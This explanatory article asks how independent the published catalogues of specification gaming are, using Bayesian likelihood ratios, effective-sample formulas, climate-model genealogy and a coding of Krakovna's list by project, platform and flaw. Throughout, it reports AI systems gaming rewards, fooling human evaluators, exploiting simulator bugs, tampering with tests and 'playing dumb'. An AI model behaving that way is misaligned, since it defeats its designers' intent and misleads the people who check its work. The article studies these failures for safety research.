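# How Independent Are the Documented Cases of Specification Gaming?

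## What are the catalogues of specification gaming, and what are they used to show?

Specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, is behaviour that satisfies an AI system's literal objective without achieving the outcome its designers intended. Since 2018 several groups have published catalogues of such cases, and AI safety researchers cite them as evidence that optimizers find loopholes almost everywhere. The catalogues support that conclusion more strongly if their cases come from many separate sources.

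In one of the best-known examples, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a program at the AI company DeepMind to control a simulated robot arm and stack one Lego brick on another. A program that starts with random movements will almost never stack two bricks by luck, so the team also rewarded partial progress. In one published version, the program earned 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for stacking it. The team measured grasping by the brick's height, reasoning that a brick 3 cm above the table must be in the gripper. But while they were still designing these rewards, they calculated the grasping reward from the wrong part of the brick, which was its bottom face, as Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming*. The easiest way to raise the bottom of a brick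 is to turn it upside down, so the arm flipped the brick over and collected the reward.

The arm learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. The designers write a rule that calculates the reward, as a number, from what happens. Other cases come from evolutionary algorithms, which copy a population of candidate designs with random changes and breed the next generation from the candidates that score best. The scoring rule is called the fitness function. For a walking robot, it might be the distance the robot covers before it falls. Most of the training takes place in software. A simulator computes roughly how a physical system, such as an arm and two bricks, would behave. An emulator reproduces another machine, such as an old games console, closely enough to run its programs.

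### Three catalogues

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), the oldest of the three main catalogues, grew out of research on evolutionary algorithms. It contains 32 anecdotes from the work of more than 50 researchers, chosen from 90 submissions. The anecdotes cover surprising results in general and are sorted into four groups. Two of the groups are gaming: fitness functions that failed to express what the experimenter wanted, and evolution exploiting bugs that nobody knew about. The other two are solutions better than the experimenters had thought possible and solutions that resemble those of living things. The collection therefore contains fewer than 32 cases of gaming.

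The standard reference began in April 2018, when Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, merged several scattered lists into one spreadsheet (*Specification gaming examples in AI*, 2018). This master list has a row for each case and a form for submitting more. It opened with 30 cases and had around 60 by April 2020. A copy that a third party stored in April 2024, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 rows. The copy is probably older than its storage date, and the live list probably longer, because the copy's newest case dates from 2021 and it lacks two rows about Microsoft's Bing chatbot that were on the live list in 2023. The list is still in use. Slime Mold Time Mold's blog post *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* (August 2026) opens with three exploits from it and mentions "dozens more".

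Whether a case belongs on the list is a matter of judgement. Krakovna conceded at the start that the category is "somewhat vague" and limited it to clear hacks, excluding solutions that are merely poor. A hack can also look a lot like a brilliant idea. Move 37, played by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo in 2016, astonished expert players. Krakovna and colleagues place it at one end of a spectrum and the flipped brick at the other, and they add that no objective test separates the two ends.

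In August 2026, Dharna, Lu and colleagues published the newest catalogue, *AI Finds A Way*. It presents 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented, from the work of more than 100 researchers. They describe it as a sequel to the 2018 collection, with a wider scope that includes language models and AI for science. Like its predecessor, it covers successes as well as gaming. The successes include Move 37 and a quantum optics experiment designed by an algorithm whose author had thought the experiment impossible.

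Dharna and colleagues also distinguish two overlapping kinds of gaming, one where the reward is flawed and one where the reward is reasonable but the environment has a flaw that agents can exploit. One project on the video game StarCraft II produced both. The researchers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, some of which have shields that regenerate. The agents learned to put off killing these units, wait for the shields to recover and damage them again. After the researchers fixed the reward, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

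The counts of 32, 62 and 26 can't be added to give 120 cases, because some entries are successes and some cases appear in more than one catalogue. For example, both the master list and *AI Finds A Way* include a racing boat that circled a lagoon hitting the same targets, and a robot hand that hovered between a camera and an object so that it only seemed to be grasping it. The compilers overlap too. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune were lead organisers of the 2018 collection and co-wrote the 2026 one with Krakovna.

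### The inference from many cases

Krakovna has made the clearest argument for collecting many cases. In a later comment on the list, she observed that people who hear about a single case tend to reply that the designer can just close the loophole. That reply is easy to make about the brick, where Krakovna and colleagues describe a repair that requires the top face of the red brick to be above its bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. Fifty cases make the reply much harder to sustain. Any one loophole looks obvious in hindsight, but a designer who relies on patches has to foresee all of them, including those nobody has seen yet. Krakovna concludes that closing loopholes one at a time does not scale and that the problem needs a general solution.

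This is a good argument if the fifty loopholes are really different. If forty of them came from one error in a widely used simulator, correcting it would close all forty, and patching would look like a sensible policy.

Lehman and colleagues go further, though more tentatively, suggesting that surprises of this sort may be "a universal property of all complex evolving systems". They acknowledge that they have no formal proof and base the suggestion on the diversity of their anecdotes. The property is also broader than gaming, because it includes surprises that delight the experimenter, so quoting the line as evidence that gaming is universal stretches its meaning.

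Dharna and colleagues argue that reward hacking is not specific to any particular algorithm, because different optimization methods have arrived at similar exploits. In the 1990s the computer artist Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures for horizontal speed, and some became tall, rigid towers that scored well by toppling over. Much later, a reinforcement learning agent that could alter its own body found a closely related trick. They also cite a six-legged robot that an evolutionary method taught to travel upside down, without using its feet, and a humanoid that moved along on its hips.

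That conclusion seems right, but it is narrow. The optimizers differ across the four cases, but the task is nearly the same in each, an artificial body learning to move. The recurrence is good evidence that no single algorithm is to blame. It doesn't show whether the problem comes from optimization in general or from something about scoring bodies on how they move.

### Four different claims

Readers of the catalogues tend to conflate four claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that gaming *can happen*. The others are that it is *common*, that it occurs *across many kinds of system*, and that it takes *many different forms*.

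One sound case is enough to show that specification gaming can happen, and another hundred would add almost nothing to that point. The Lego arm is such a case, because the people who built the system reported it, identified the mistake in the reward and published a video. One reviewer of *Specification gaming examples in AI* valued the list as a "proof of concept" to show people who doubt that such things occur. For that purpose, the entries don't need to be independent of one another.

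The catalogues can't show that gaming is common, because that requires a rate. They count cases of gaming, but not the occasions on which gaming could have occurred and somebody would have noticed. If the 62 rows came from 600 comparable projects, the rate would be about 10%. If they came from 60,000, it would be about 0.1%, and the list would look the same. No catalogue is meant to record the occasions on which an optimizer did what its designers wanted. For example, the master list has a row for the flip in Popov and colleagues' experiments, but none for the successful stacking after they corrected their rewards. The trained arm then stacked the bricks properly in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

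It is also unclear what to count as an occasion. It could be a project, a reward function or a single training run, and the count varies greatly depending on the choice. Popov and colleagues, for example, compared four reward functions for the full stacking task and trained ten agents under each experimental condition, all within one project. Independence matters for the rate too, because counting near-duplicates as separate cases inflates the rate even when the denominator is right.

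The claim that gaming occurs across many kinds of system doesn't depend on how common gaming is in any of them. One solid case from each kind would support the claim. But the kinds have to differ in ways that could matter, such as the learning algorithm, the simulated world and the people who wrote the reward, so fifty cases from one simulator show only that gaming happens in that simulator.

The claim about many forms depends on the number of distinct failure sources, meaning the kinds of flaw that cases exploit. The number of teams is a poor guide to this, because one project can find quite different flaws, as the StarCraft project did, and two laboratories that have never been in contact can make the same mistake. Krakovna's argument about fifty loopholes relies on this claim, and it also requires that new kinds of flaw keep appearing. If they do, Krakovna is right that patching will not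 keep up, but if most new entries repeat flaws already on the list, a finite set of fixes might solve much of the problem. The total length of the list doesn't show which is happening.

### The doubt about shared sources

In 2023 Rose Hadshar, who was collecting evidence on AI risk claims for a project with the research group AI Impacts, asked for real-world examples of specification gaming and related problems. She said that nearly all the examples in the existing collections came from demonstrations or toy environments, not deployed systems. The discussion that followed produced three candidates from the master list. One was a hobbyist's Roomba that was rewarded for speed and penalised for hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on the back. The other two were controversies about the Bing chatbot, and the person who listed them admitted not seeing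 the connection to specification gaming.

Hadshar's remark is about realism, but it also bears on independence. A toy environment is enough to show that gaming can happen, but researchers seldom build one from scratch. They use the same simulators and emulated games, copy one another's ways of writing rewards, and share the resulting stories within a fairly small community. Cases listed separately on a spreadsheet may therefore have much of this in common.

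Reports from deployed systems have since become plentiful. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 public reports from users about misbehaving AI agents, 217 of which an automatic classifier labelled as reward hacking. These reports partly address Hadshar's complaint about realism, but they do much less to resolve the other difficulties. The 217 reports are 6% of the complaints in the collection, not of the tasks that people gave to agents, and all of them concern one broad type of system.

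The master list's sixty-odd rows may trace back to a few physics simulators, one collection of Atari games, a handful of habits in reward design, and a small circle of laboratories and list-makers. If so, they provide much less information than the same number of independent cases would. The Lego arm alone would still show that specification gaming happens, but the case for calling it common, widespread and endlessly varied would rest on a smaller number of separate sources.

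## When do several cases count as several pieces of evidence?

Two cases are independent evidence about a hypothesis if, once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning of one case does not change the probability of the other. Here the hypothesis is that optimizers find loopholes almost everywhere. To apply the definition, we suppose first that the hypothesis is true and then that it is false, and ask each time whether learning of one case would make the other more likely.

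Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, call this conditional probabilistic independence. They write H for the hypothesis and E₁ and E₂ for two pieces of evidence, each of which supports H on its own. Reading the upright bar as "given that", they require

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H)

and the same equation with "H is false" in place of H.

The definition holds the truth of the hypothesis fixed because effects of a common cause tend to occur together. In Stegenga and Menon's medical example, a bacterial infection of the blood causes both internal bleeding and inflammation of the lymph system. In the general population, people with one symptom are more likely to have the other. But once a doctor knows whether a patient has the infection, learning about the bleeding doesn't change the probability of inflammation. The doctor can therefore treat the symptoms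 as two separate pieces of evidence for the infection.

Cases of specification gaming can be correlated without weakening the evidence for the general claim that optimization itself tends to find loopholes. If that claim is true, a case at one laboratory should make us expect another at the next. Correlation weakens the evidence when it has a different cause, one that would make the cases occur together even if the claim were false. An error in a shared physics engine, the software that computes how simulated bodies move and collide, is such a cause. Ten programs that exploit the same error would appear as ten entries in a catalogue even if optimizers found no loopholes anywhere else.

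Biologists were once misled in this way. During the 1950s and 1960s they reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it in several species, under both electron and light microscopes, and after preserving the cells by several methods. But all the early evidence relied on the same technique for preparing samples, and most scientists eventually concluded that mesosomes were an artifact.

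But a shared weak point doesn't make the hypothesis false. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty used six kinds of test to argue that the substance that transforms one type of bacterium into another is DNA. All six relied on the same purification method, and critics objected that as much as 5% of the purified substance could be protein, which the chemical tests of the day would have missed. The hypothesis was correct even though the objection was fair. Similarly, finding shared sources behind the catalogues would weaken the argument for the general claim, but it wouldn't show that gaming is rare.

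### One simulator or five

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that if the general claim is true, a capable optimizer will find an exploit in every simulator. If the claim is false, it will find one only in defective simulators, which make up 30% of all simulators.

Researchers now report five exploits, all from one simulator. If the general claim is true, the probability of this evidence is 1. If the claim is false, the probability is 0.3, because that is the chance that this simulator is defective, and a defective simulator will keep yielding exploits. The ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the evidence favours the claim. Here it is 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The first exploit alone gave the same ratio, so the other four added no further support for the claim.

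Suppose instead that the five exploits come from five separately built simulators with independent defects. If the general claim is false, all five simulators have to be defective, which has probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.3⁵, or about 412. When evidence is independent in the sense defined above, the ratios for the separate pieces multiply.

By Bayes' theorem, the odds on a claim after seeing the evidence are the earlier odds times the likelihood ratio. A reader who first gave the general claim a 10% chance should therefore give it about 27% after seeing five exploits from one simulator, but about 98% after seeing one exploit from each of five simulators.

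Separately built simulators can still share defects, because their programmers may have copied the same component or made the same mistake. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all five simulators depend on a common component, in which case there is a 30% chance that all of them are defective and a 70% chance that none is. Otherwise, each has an independent 30% chance of being defective. If the general claim is false, the probability of five exploits is then 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3⁵, or about 0.032, and the likelihood ratio falls from 412 to 31.

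| Chance that all five simulators share a component | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the general claim, starting from 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 412 | 98% |
| 1% | 185 | 95% |
| 10% | 31 | 78% |
| 20% | 16 | 64% |
| 50% | 6.6 | 42% |
| 100% | 3.3 | 27% |

Even a 1% chance of a common component more than halves the ratio. With a 10% chance, the ratio can't exceed 1/(0.1 × 0.3), or about 33, however many simulators are added, because one shared defect would explain a thousand exploits as easily as five.

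The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the gap between one simulator and five is not very sensitive to them. If only 90% of simulators would yield exploits when the general claim is true, the ratios become 3 for one simulator and 243 for five independent ones. The example makes a more serious simplification by assuming that nobody chose the five simulators because they had yielded exploits. If researchers had tried a hundred simulators and published only the five most entertaining failures, about thirty defective simulators would have yielded exploits even if the general claim were false, and the five reports would provide almost no evidence about it.

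### The effective number of cases

Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem. Pupils in the same class tend to give similar answers, so thirty pupils from one class tell a surveyor less about a country's schools than thirty pupils from thirty classes do. If the answers vary with variance s² and are independent, the average of n answers has variance s²/n. If every pair of answers has correlation r, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The effective number is the number of independent answers that would have given an equally precise average:

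n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the 62 cases in the stored copy of Krakovna's master list have an average correlation (r) of 0.1, which most researchers would call weak, their effective number (n_eff) is about 8.7. As the number of cases grows, n_eff approaches 1/r, so adding cases at this correlation would never raise it above 10. The 62 cases would count as about 38 if r were 0.01, and as about 3 if r were 0.3.

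Nobody knows r for the catalogues of specification gaming, so the formula can only show how sensitive the effective number is to dependence. Researchers could not estimate r from the lists alone, because they would need to know how often two related projects both produced gaming, how often only one did, and how often neither did. They would also have to exclude any correlation that comes from optimization itself, since that is not a defect. A single r for the whole list is also crude, because two walking robots in one simulator surely have more in common than a walking robot and a chatbot.

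The effective number of cases also depends on the question. The survey formula applies to the precision of an average, such as the rate of gaming across projects. In the simulator example, a 10% chance of a common component produces a correlation of exactly 0.1 between any two simulators' defects, so by the formula, the five simulators count as 3.6 independent ones. But their likelihood ratio is 31, which is what slightly fewer than three independent simulators would give. The same weak correlation can therefore weaken an argument against a rival explanation more than it reduces the precision of an estimated rate.

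When correlations are out of reach, one can at least sort the cases by source and ask how evenly they are spread. The usual tool is a diversity index, which ecologists apply to species and economists to the market shares of firms. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares:

D = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

where p₁ is the share of cases that come from source 1, and so on. If four simulators each supplied a quarter of the cases, D would be 4. Suppose instead that one simulator supplied 40 of 62 cases and 22 others supplied one each. There would be 23 simulators on the list, but D would be only about 2.4.

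Unlike n_eff, the index needs only a count, so anyone can calculate it from a catalogue that records its sources. But deciding what counts as one source, such as whether two versions of a simulator are one or two, can change the index considerably. The index also doesn't account for resemblance between categories. If five simulators each supply a fifth of the cases, D is 5 even if all five contain the same copied error.

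### When varied evidence confirms less

The argument so far has relied on the assumption that, other things being equal, a more varied body of evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Philosophers call this the variety-of-evidence thesis. It has exceptions, and some of them are relevant to the catalogues.

In *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications* (2001), Fitelson treated two pieces of evidence as independent if each supports the hypothesis to the same degree whether or not we already know the other. If two such pieces each support the hypothesis, they support it more together than either does alone. Evidence that is independent in the sense defined at the start of this section meets Fitelson's condition.

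This shows that a second independent piece of evidence helps, but not that it always helps more than a dependent one would. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) compared the two directly. In its model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer whose positive readings are unrelated to the facts. A scientist gets two positive readings about the same prediction of a hypothesis, either from one instrument or from two independent ones.

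In one of their examples, the hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.5, and its prediction comes true 90% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Each instrument has only a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives positive readings at random 20% of the time. Two positive readings raise the probability of the hypothesis to 0.80 if they come from one instrument, but only to 0.77 if they come from separate instruments. An unreliable instrument would seldom give two positive readings in a row, so getting two from the same instrument is evidence that it works. Two positive readings from one instrument support the hypothesis more than two from separate instruments whenever (1 − a)(1 − ρ) is greater than one half, where ρ is the chance that an instrument is reliable and a is the chance that an unreliable one gives a positive reading.

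*The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (Claveau, 2013) objected to the randomizer. A broken instrument often errs in the same direction every time, so Claveau modelled unreliable sources as systematically biased. With that change, two fully independent sources always confirm more strongly than two readings from one source. But independence comes in degrees. Claveau cites the ICARUS experiment's test of whether neutrinos had travelled faster than light, which was only partly independent of the OPERA experiment. When he allowed for intermediate degrees, a small increase in independence could sometimes reduce confirmation, but only for sources at least 82% likely to be unreliable.

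In *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, Landes (2020) traced this last result to Claveau's measure of partial independence, which he showed to be inconsistent in two respects. Claveau's counterexamples disappear with a simpler measure, but the exceptions in Bovens and Hartmann's model remain, so Landes did not conclude that the thesis always holds. In *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, Osimani and Landes (2023) also found exceptions, using a model in which even reliable sources make mistakes and unreliable ones tend to give positive reports.

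The simulator example has the structure of Claveau's model. A sound simulator yields an exploit only if the general claim is true, while a defective one yields an exploit regardless, just as a biased instrument gives the same reading whatever the facts. Most catalogued cases raise the same kind of doubt. Readers suspect that the exploit was real but had a local cause, and five more exploits with the same cause don't remove that suspicion. They seldom suspect that the laboratory invented the exploit, so Bovens and Hartmann's exception matters less here than it would for an anonymous or second-hand report, where a consistent record could be a reason to trust the source.

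Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, found a different exception. They distinguish between sources that fail for separate reasons and evidence that tests separate consequences of a hypothesis, and they show that varying the consequences can weaken support for the hypothesis. In one of their examples, a source is 75% likely to be reliable, and the consequence it tests almost never occurs if the hypothesis is false but occurs only a third of the time if it is true. One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.79. A second positive report from that source about the same consequence leaves it at 0.79, while one about a different consequence lowers it to 0.67. Each consequence was unlikely to occur, so positive reports of both suggest that the source gives positive reports regardless of the truth.

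Such reversals cover 28% of the possible parameter values in their model when the reports share a source, and 18% when the sources are independent. These percentages don't estimate how often scientists run into the problem. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". Their example is relevant to catalogues because a list that admits only successes resembles a source that always gives a positive report. A wide range of entries is not by itself a reason to trust such a list as a sample.

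Stegenga and Menon show that a difference in materials and methods is not enough for independence either. In their example, a detective has a list of murder suspects, half of them from La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Each trait is found in 60% of the La Jolla suspects and 40% of the others, so each clue points to La Jolla. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together point away from it. The clues therefore fail the definition of independence, even though the tests for hair and blood have nothing important in common.

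They concede that the example is contrived and that the definition is hard to apply, because an investigator has to know how all the pieces of evidence depend on one another. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), goes further and argues that probabilistic independence is the wrong account of what scientists want from varied evidence. His main example is Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a fluid. In 1827 Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water and at first suspected that the cause was peculiar to that plant, but other pollens moved too. He then considered whether living matter had a vital force, but powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, also moved.

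Brown's experiments were far from independent. They shared most of their equipment and conditions, and if the vital force had been real, seeing one kind of pollen move would have been an excellent reason to expect the next to move. According to Schupbach, the experiments were valuable because each new one could rule out an explanation that the earlier ones had not. Mineral dust, for example, should move if molecules in the fluid push the particles around, but stay still if the movement comes from a vital force. On this account, evidence is diverse to the extent that it eliminates rival explanations in this way.

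Stegenga and Menon reply that conditional independence is still a good account of one kind of independent evidence. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris 2025) examines the limits of Schupbach's account when the agreeing results come from models. The two approaches work well together for the catalogues. Independence explains how much a new case can add, and Schupbach's approach gives a practical way to look for independence, by listing the rival explanations and asking which of them the new case could rule out. Another walking robot in the same simulator does not rule out a simulator error. The backwards-driving Roomba does rule one out for its own case, because it was a physical robot, but it does not rule out careless reward design.

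### Shared code in climate models

Climate scientists have had to deal with shared sources. Projections of global warming often average the results of many climate models, programs that simulate the atmosphere, oceans and land. The average is more convincing if the models are independent, but modelling centres copy code from one another and submit several versions of the same program.

Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, looked for family relationships among climate models by grouping them according to how similar their simulated temperature or rainfall was across space and time. The groups brought together models from the same institution, models with versions of the same atmospheric component, and successive versions of a single model. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013), in *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there*, found that most models in the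 next generation were closely tied to their predecessors, though the new generation agreed better with observations.

Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, compared 24 climate models with observations from 1979 to 1999 for 35 quantities, such as rainfall and cloud cover. After removing the error pattern the models shared, they measured how similar the remaining errors were. The 24 models carried as much information as about 9 independent models by one method, and about 7.5 by another. They estimated that one more model would add between 1% and 1.5% to the total, while an independent model would have added about 4%.

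Pennell and Reichler calculated the lower figure using a formula with the same form as the diversity index. They tabulated the correlations between the models' errors and found the table's eigenvalues, which measure how much of the variation lies along each separate pattern. Each eigenvalue's share of the total replaces a category's share in the index.

Pennell and Reichler's results vary with the choices behind them. The effective number ranged from about 3 to about 15 depending on the climate quantity, and the eigenvalue method gave only 3 or 4 for the whole set when they left the common error pattern in. The choice of formula matters just as much. For 62 cases that all have correlations of 0.1 with one another, the eigenvalue formula gives about 38 and the survey formula gives 8.7, because the first counts distinct patterns and the second measures the precision of an average. The qualitative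 finding is firmer than any of these numbers. Nine pairs of models were especially similar, and the models in each pair came from the same centre or shared code. But Pennell and Reichler found similarities throughout the whole set, not only within such pairs.

However, Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022) point out in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* that two models may produce similar output because they share code or because both have come close to the truth. Modellers hope for the second kind of agreement, and a method that penalised it would discard good evidence. This is again dependence through the hypothesised cause, and output alone can't distinguish it from dependence through copied code.

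Kuma and colleagues therefore traced the code. They used published papers, model documentation and the websites of modelling centres to reconstruct the ancestry of 167 climate models, 114 of which had taken part in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, the main international comparison. Many models had started as copies of others under new names, so someone who saw only the names could easily have thought they were developed independently. In the published version, Kuma and colleagues (2023) sorted the models into 12 main families and found that members of a family often behave alike. They then weighted the models so that large families would not dominate the averages. This reduced the difference between the last two generations of models in their estimates of how much the Earth warms in response to carbon dioxide.

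Researchers who study specification gaming can't calculate correlations as Pennell and Reichler did, because the catalogues have no equivalent of the climate models' output for the whole globe. Kuma and colleagues' method suits the catalogues better, because it needs only a record of where each program came from. For many catalogued cases, the original papers name the simulator, the reward and the people who built the system.

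## How many separate sources stand behind the main list?

Krakovna's master list contains little direct repetition. The 62 cases in the copy stored in April 2024 come from about 52 projects, counting each study, system or experiment as one project. But the cases exploit only six broad kinds of flaw, and one kind is so common that the list is only about as varied as if its cases were spread evenly across four kinds.

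These figures come from this reference's own coding of the rows, done in December 2026. The coding is based on the descriptions and credits in *Specification Gaming Examples*, the longer accounts of 17 cases by Lehman and colleagues, and public knowledge about the software and the researchers. Nobody has repeated it independently. Most rows describe a case in a sentence or two, so some could reasonably have gone into a different group.

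| Rows sorted by | Number of groups | Largest groups | Diversity index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project | 52 | Three projects with 3 rows each | 43.7 |
| Platform | 42 at most | Arcade Learning Environment 11, MuJoCo 5 | 18.5 at most |
| Laboratory | 44 at most | OpenAI and DeepMind 12 | 18.1 at most |
| Route into the list | 31 | Lehman collection 14, Gwern Branwen 10, Jan Leike 5 | 10.5 |
| Failure source | 6 | Poor score 26, other software bug 12, physics error 10, fooled evaluator or learned model 8, leaked test or data 4, physical hardware 2 | 3.8 |

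A diversity index well below the number of groups means a few groups dominate. The platform and laboratory figures are upper limits because the coding treats two projects as separate unless they are known to share something. The coding also counts OpenAI and DeepMind as one source because they ran some of the projects together.

### Projects and people

Seven projects supply 17 of the rows. Three have three rows each: Karl Sims's virtual creatures, Tom Murphy's PlayFun (a program that plays Nintendo games), and a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues in which agents learned Atari games from human feedback. Four have two rows each: an earlier study of human feedback by Christiano and colleagues, an evolutionary Atari player by Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the program-repair system GenProg, and Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that searched for useful rules of thumb. Each of the other 45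 rows comes from a different project.

A row is a somewhat arbitrary unit. Three tricks by Sims's creatures each have their own row, while one row covers four tricks by OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents. Lehman and colleagues also describe a GenProg exploit that has no row. When the fitness function limited processor use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used no processor time. Counting by project avoids most of this problem, because a project counts once no matter how many of its tricks the compiler listed.

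Separate projects can still have people in common. Dario Amodei co-wrote the report on the racing boat, both studies of human feedback and a paper about a text generator, which together supply seven rows. David Ha's work supplies three rows and Jeff Clune's another three. Treating each of these people as one source reduces the 52 projects to 45 groups and the index to about 29. Grouping projects by every shared co-author would reduce it further, but a shared co-author is often a weak connection. In Clune's three projects, soft robots exploited a physics error, neural networks that chose which food to eat exploited a pattern in the data, and an Atari-playing agent exploited a bug in the game, so Clune's involvement does little to explain them.

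### Platforms and laboratories

Eleven rows, from eight projects, concern Atari 2600 games. Only the row about *Elevator Action* mentions the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), but ALE is the standard way to run these games in research, so all eleven are coded as using it. Four more rows concern other emulated console games, three from PlayFun and one about *Sonic the Hedgehog*. Emulated games therefore account for 15 rows, almost a quarter of the list.

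The physics engine MuJoCo appears by name in one row, about a simulated cheetah that was rewarded for speed and ended up spinning. Three more cases took place in environments built on MuJoCo: the Lego arm, the hide-and-seek agents, and an arm that moved a table instead of the block on it. The simulated robot hand that fooled its human evaluators very probably used MuJoCo too, which would bring the total to five cases. The platform index rises to about 20 if only the cheetah counts as a MuJoCo case, and falls to about 13 if all the emulated console games count as one platform.

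The eleven Atari rows share a platform, the ALE, but no single correction to it could have prevented them all. In four rows the agent took advantage of a bug in the game or emulator, in four it exploited errors in a learned model of the reward, and in three it found a poor way to collect points.

About a dozen rows come from OpenAI, DeepMind or the two together. Five come from OpenAI alone: the CoastRunners racing boat, the hide-and-seek agents, a *Montezuma's Revenge* player, the *Sonic* agent and a text generator. Two come from DeepMind alone: the Lego arm and an agent that tricked a wall-mounted sensor. The remaining five come from the two companies' two joint studies of human feedback. Only six of these rows link to the companies' own websites, and the rest can be traced to the companies through the authors' employers.

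The total depends on how rows are assigned to organizations. The arm that moved the table worked in an OpenAI environment, but an outside user reported it. A paper on planning with learned models had authors from OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley. Researchers working elsewhere at Google wrote or co-wrote the sources of five more rows, including all three of Ha's. Adding those five to the twelve would bring the total for Google and OpenAI to 17 rows, or 27% of the list.

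Counted by project, the two laboratories' share is slightly smaller, at 9 of 52 (17%). Whether that is a lot depends on how much of the relevant research they did, which can't be worked out from the list.

### Routes into the list

The list is more concentrated by route than by project, platform or laboratory. Fourteen rows came through the Lehman collection, including two uncredited rows that give it as their original source. Another ten credit the writer Gwern Branwen, wholly or partly, so these two routes account for 39% of the list. Five rows credit Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2020 article *Specification gaming* with Krakovna. Matthew Rahtz and Ramana Kumar, who also co-wrote it, have one row each. Four rows came from anonymous submissions and six others have no credit. The index is 10.5 with those ten rows counted as separate routes, and would be 8.4 if they all came by one route.

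Cases that reached the list by the same route can still be independent events. The 14 rows from the Lehman collection come from 11 projects, and Sims's creatures fell over in 1994, long before the mailing-list appeal in 2018. But the route does affect which events end up on the list. The Lehman collection and Branwen together supplied 24 rows, including seven of the ten physics errors and all four cases of leaked tests or data. Without those rows, the list would cover only five of the six kinds of flaw.

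Retelling is a more serious danger, because it can produce several stories from one event, or from none. Nine of Branwen's ten rows link to his essay on this problem, *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. For decades, writers and lecturers have told of a neural network that was supposed to find tanks in photographs but learned to detect the weather or the time of day. Branwen collected many conflicting versions and concluded that the incident probably never happened. He suspects the story grew out of a question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s.

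The master list offers some protection, since each row links to a source. A few of those sources are thin, such as a tweet about a Roomba and a comment on Hacker News. Others are second-hand. The row about a soccer robot that vibrated against the ball links to a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues, but the case came from other researchers, as stated in a later version of the list.

### Kinds of flaw

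Sorting by failure source requires the most judgement. The assignments below use the list's own row titles, slightly shortened, so that readers can check them.

- **Poor score or fitness measure** (26 rows). The software worked as designed, but the designer rewarded the wrong thing or left something out: Bicycle, Block moving, Boat race, CycleGAN steganography, Dying to Teleport, both Eurisko rows, Evolved creatures (falling and pole vaulting), Football, Go pass, Gripper, Indolent Cannibals, Lego stacking, Line following robot, Long legs, Minitaur, Overkill, Pancake, Pinball nudging, Program repair (sorting), Road Runner, Roomba, Running gaits, Soccer, Tetris pass.
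- **Other software bug** (12 rows). A game, emulator or program contained an error unrelated to simulated physics: Evolved creatures (suffocation), Montezuma's Revenge (key and room), Player Disappearance, both Qbert rows, Sonic, Strategy game beta testing, Superweapons, Text generator, Tic-tac-toe memory bomb, Wall Sensor Stack.
- **Physics error** (10 rows). The simulation allowed something physically impossible: Aircraft landing, Ceiling, Evolved creatures (clapping, floor collisions, self-intersection and twitching), Half Cheetah spinning, Hide-and-seek, Impossible superposition, Walking up walls.
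- **Fooled evaluator or learned model** (8 rows). A person misjudged the behaviour, or a model trained on examples gave the wrong answer: Goal classifiers, Model-based planner, the four Reward modeling rows, Robot hand, World Models.
- **Leaked test or data** (4 rows). The system could recognise the test, tamper with it or read the answers from an irrelevant pattern: Data order (mushrooms), Playing dumb, Program repair (files), Timing attack.
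- **Physical hardware** (2 rows). The solution depended on peculiarities of real circuits or their surroundings: Logic gate, Oscillator.

At least ten of these assignments are doubtful. For example, a genetic algorithm meant to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms put all the atoms in the same place. This case is coded as a physics error because the energy model permitted it. But the model also supplied the fitness score, and Lehman and colleagues classify the case as a misspecified fitness function. Another doubtful case is the Q\*bert agent that went off a cliff with its enemy. In the master list, the agent earns enough points for an extra life each time, which makes the problem a poorly designed score. In Lehman and colleagues' account, a known bug prevents the game from counting the death, which makes it a software error.

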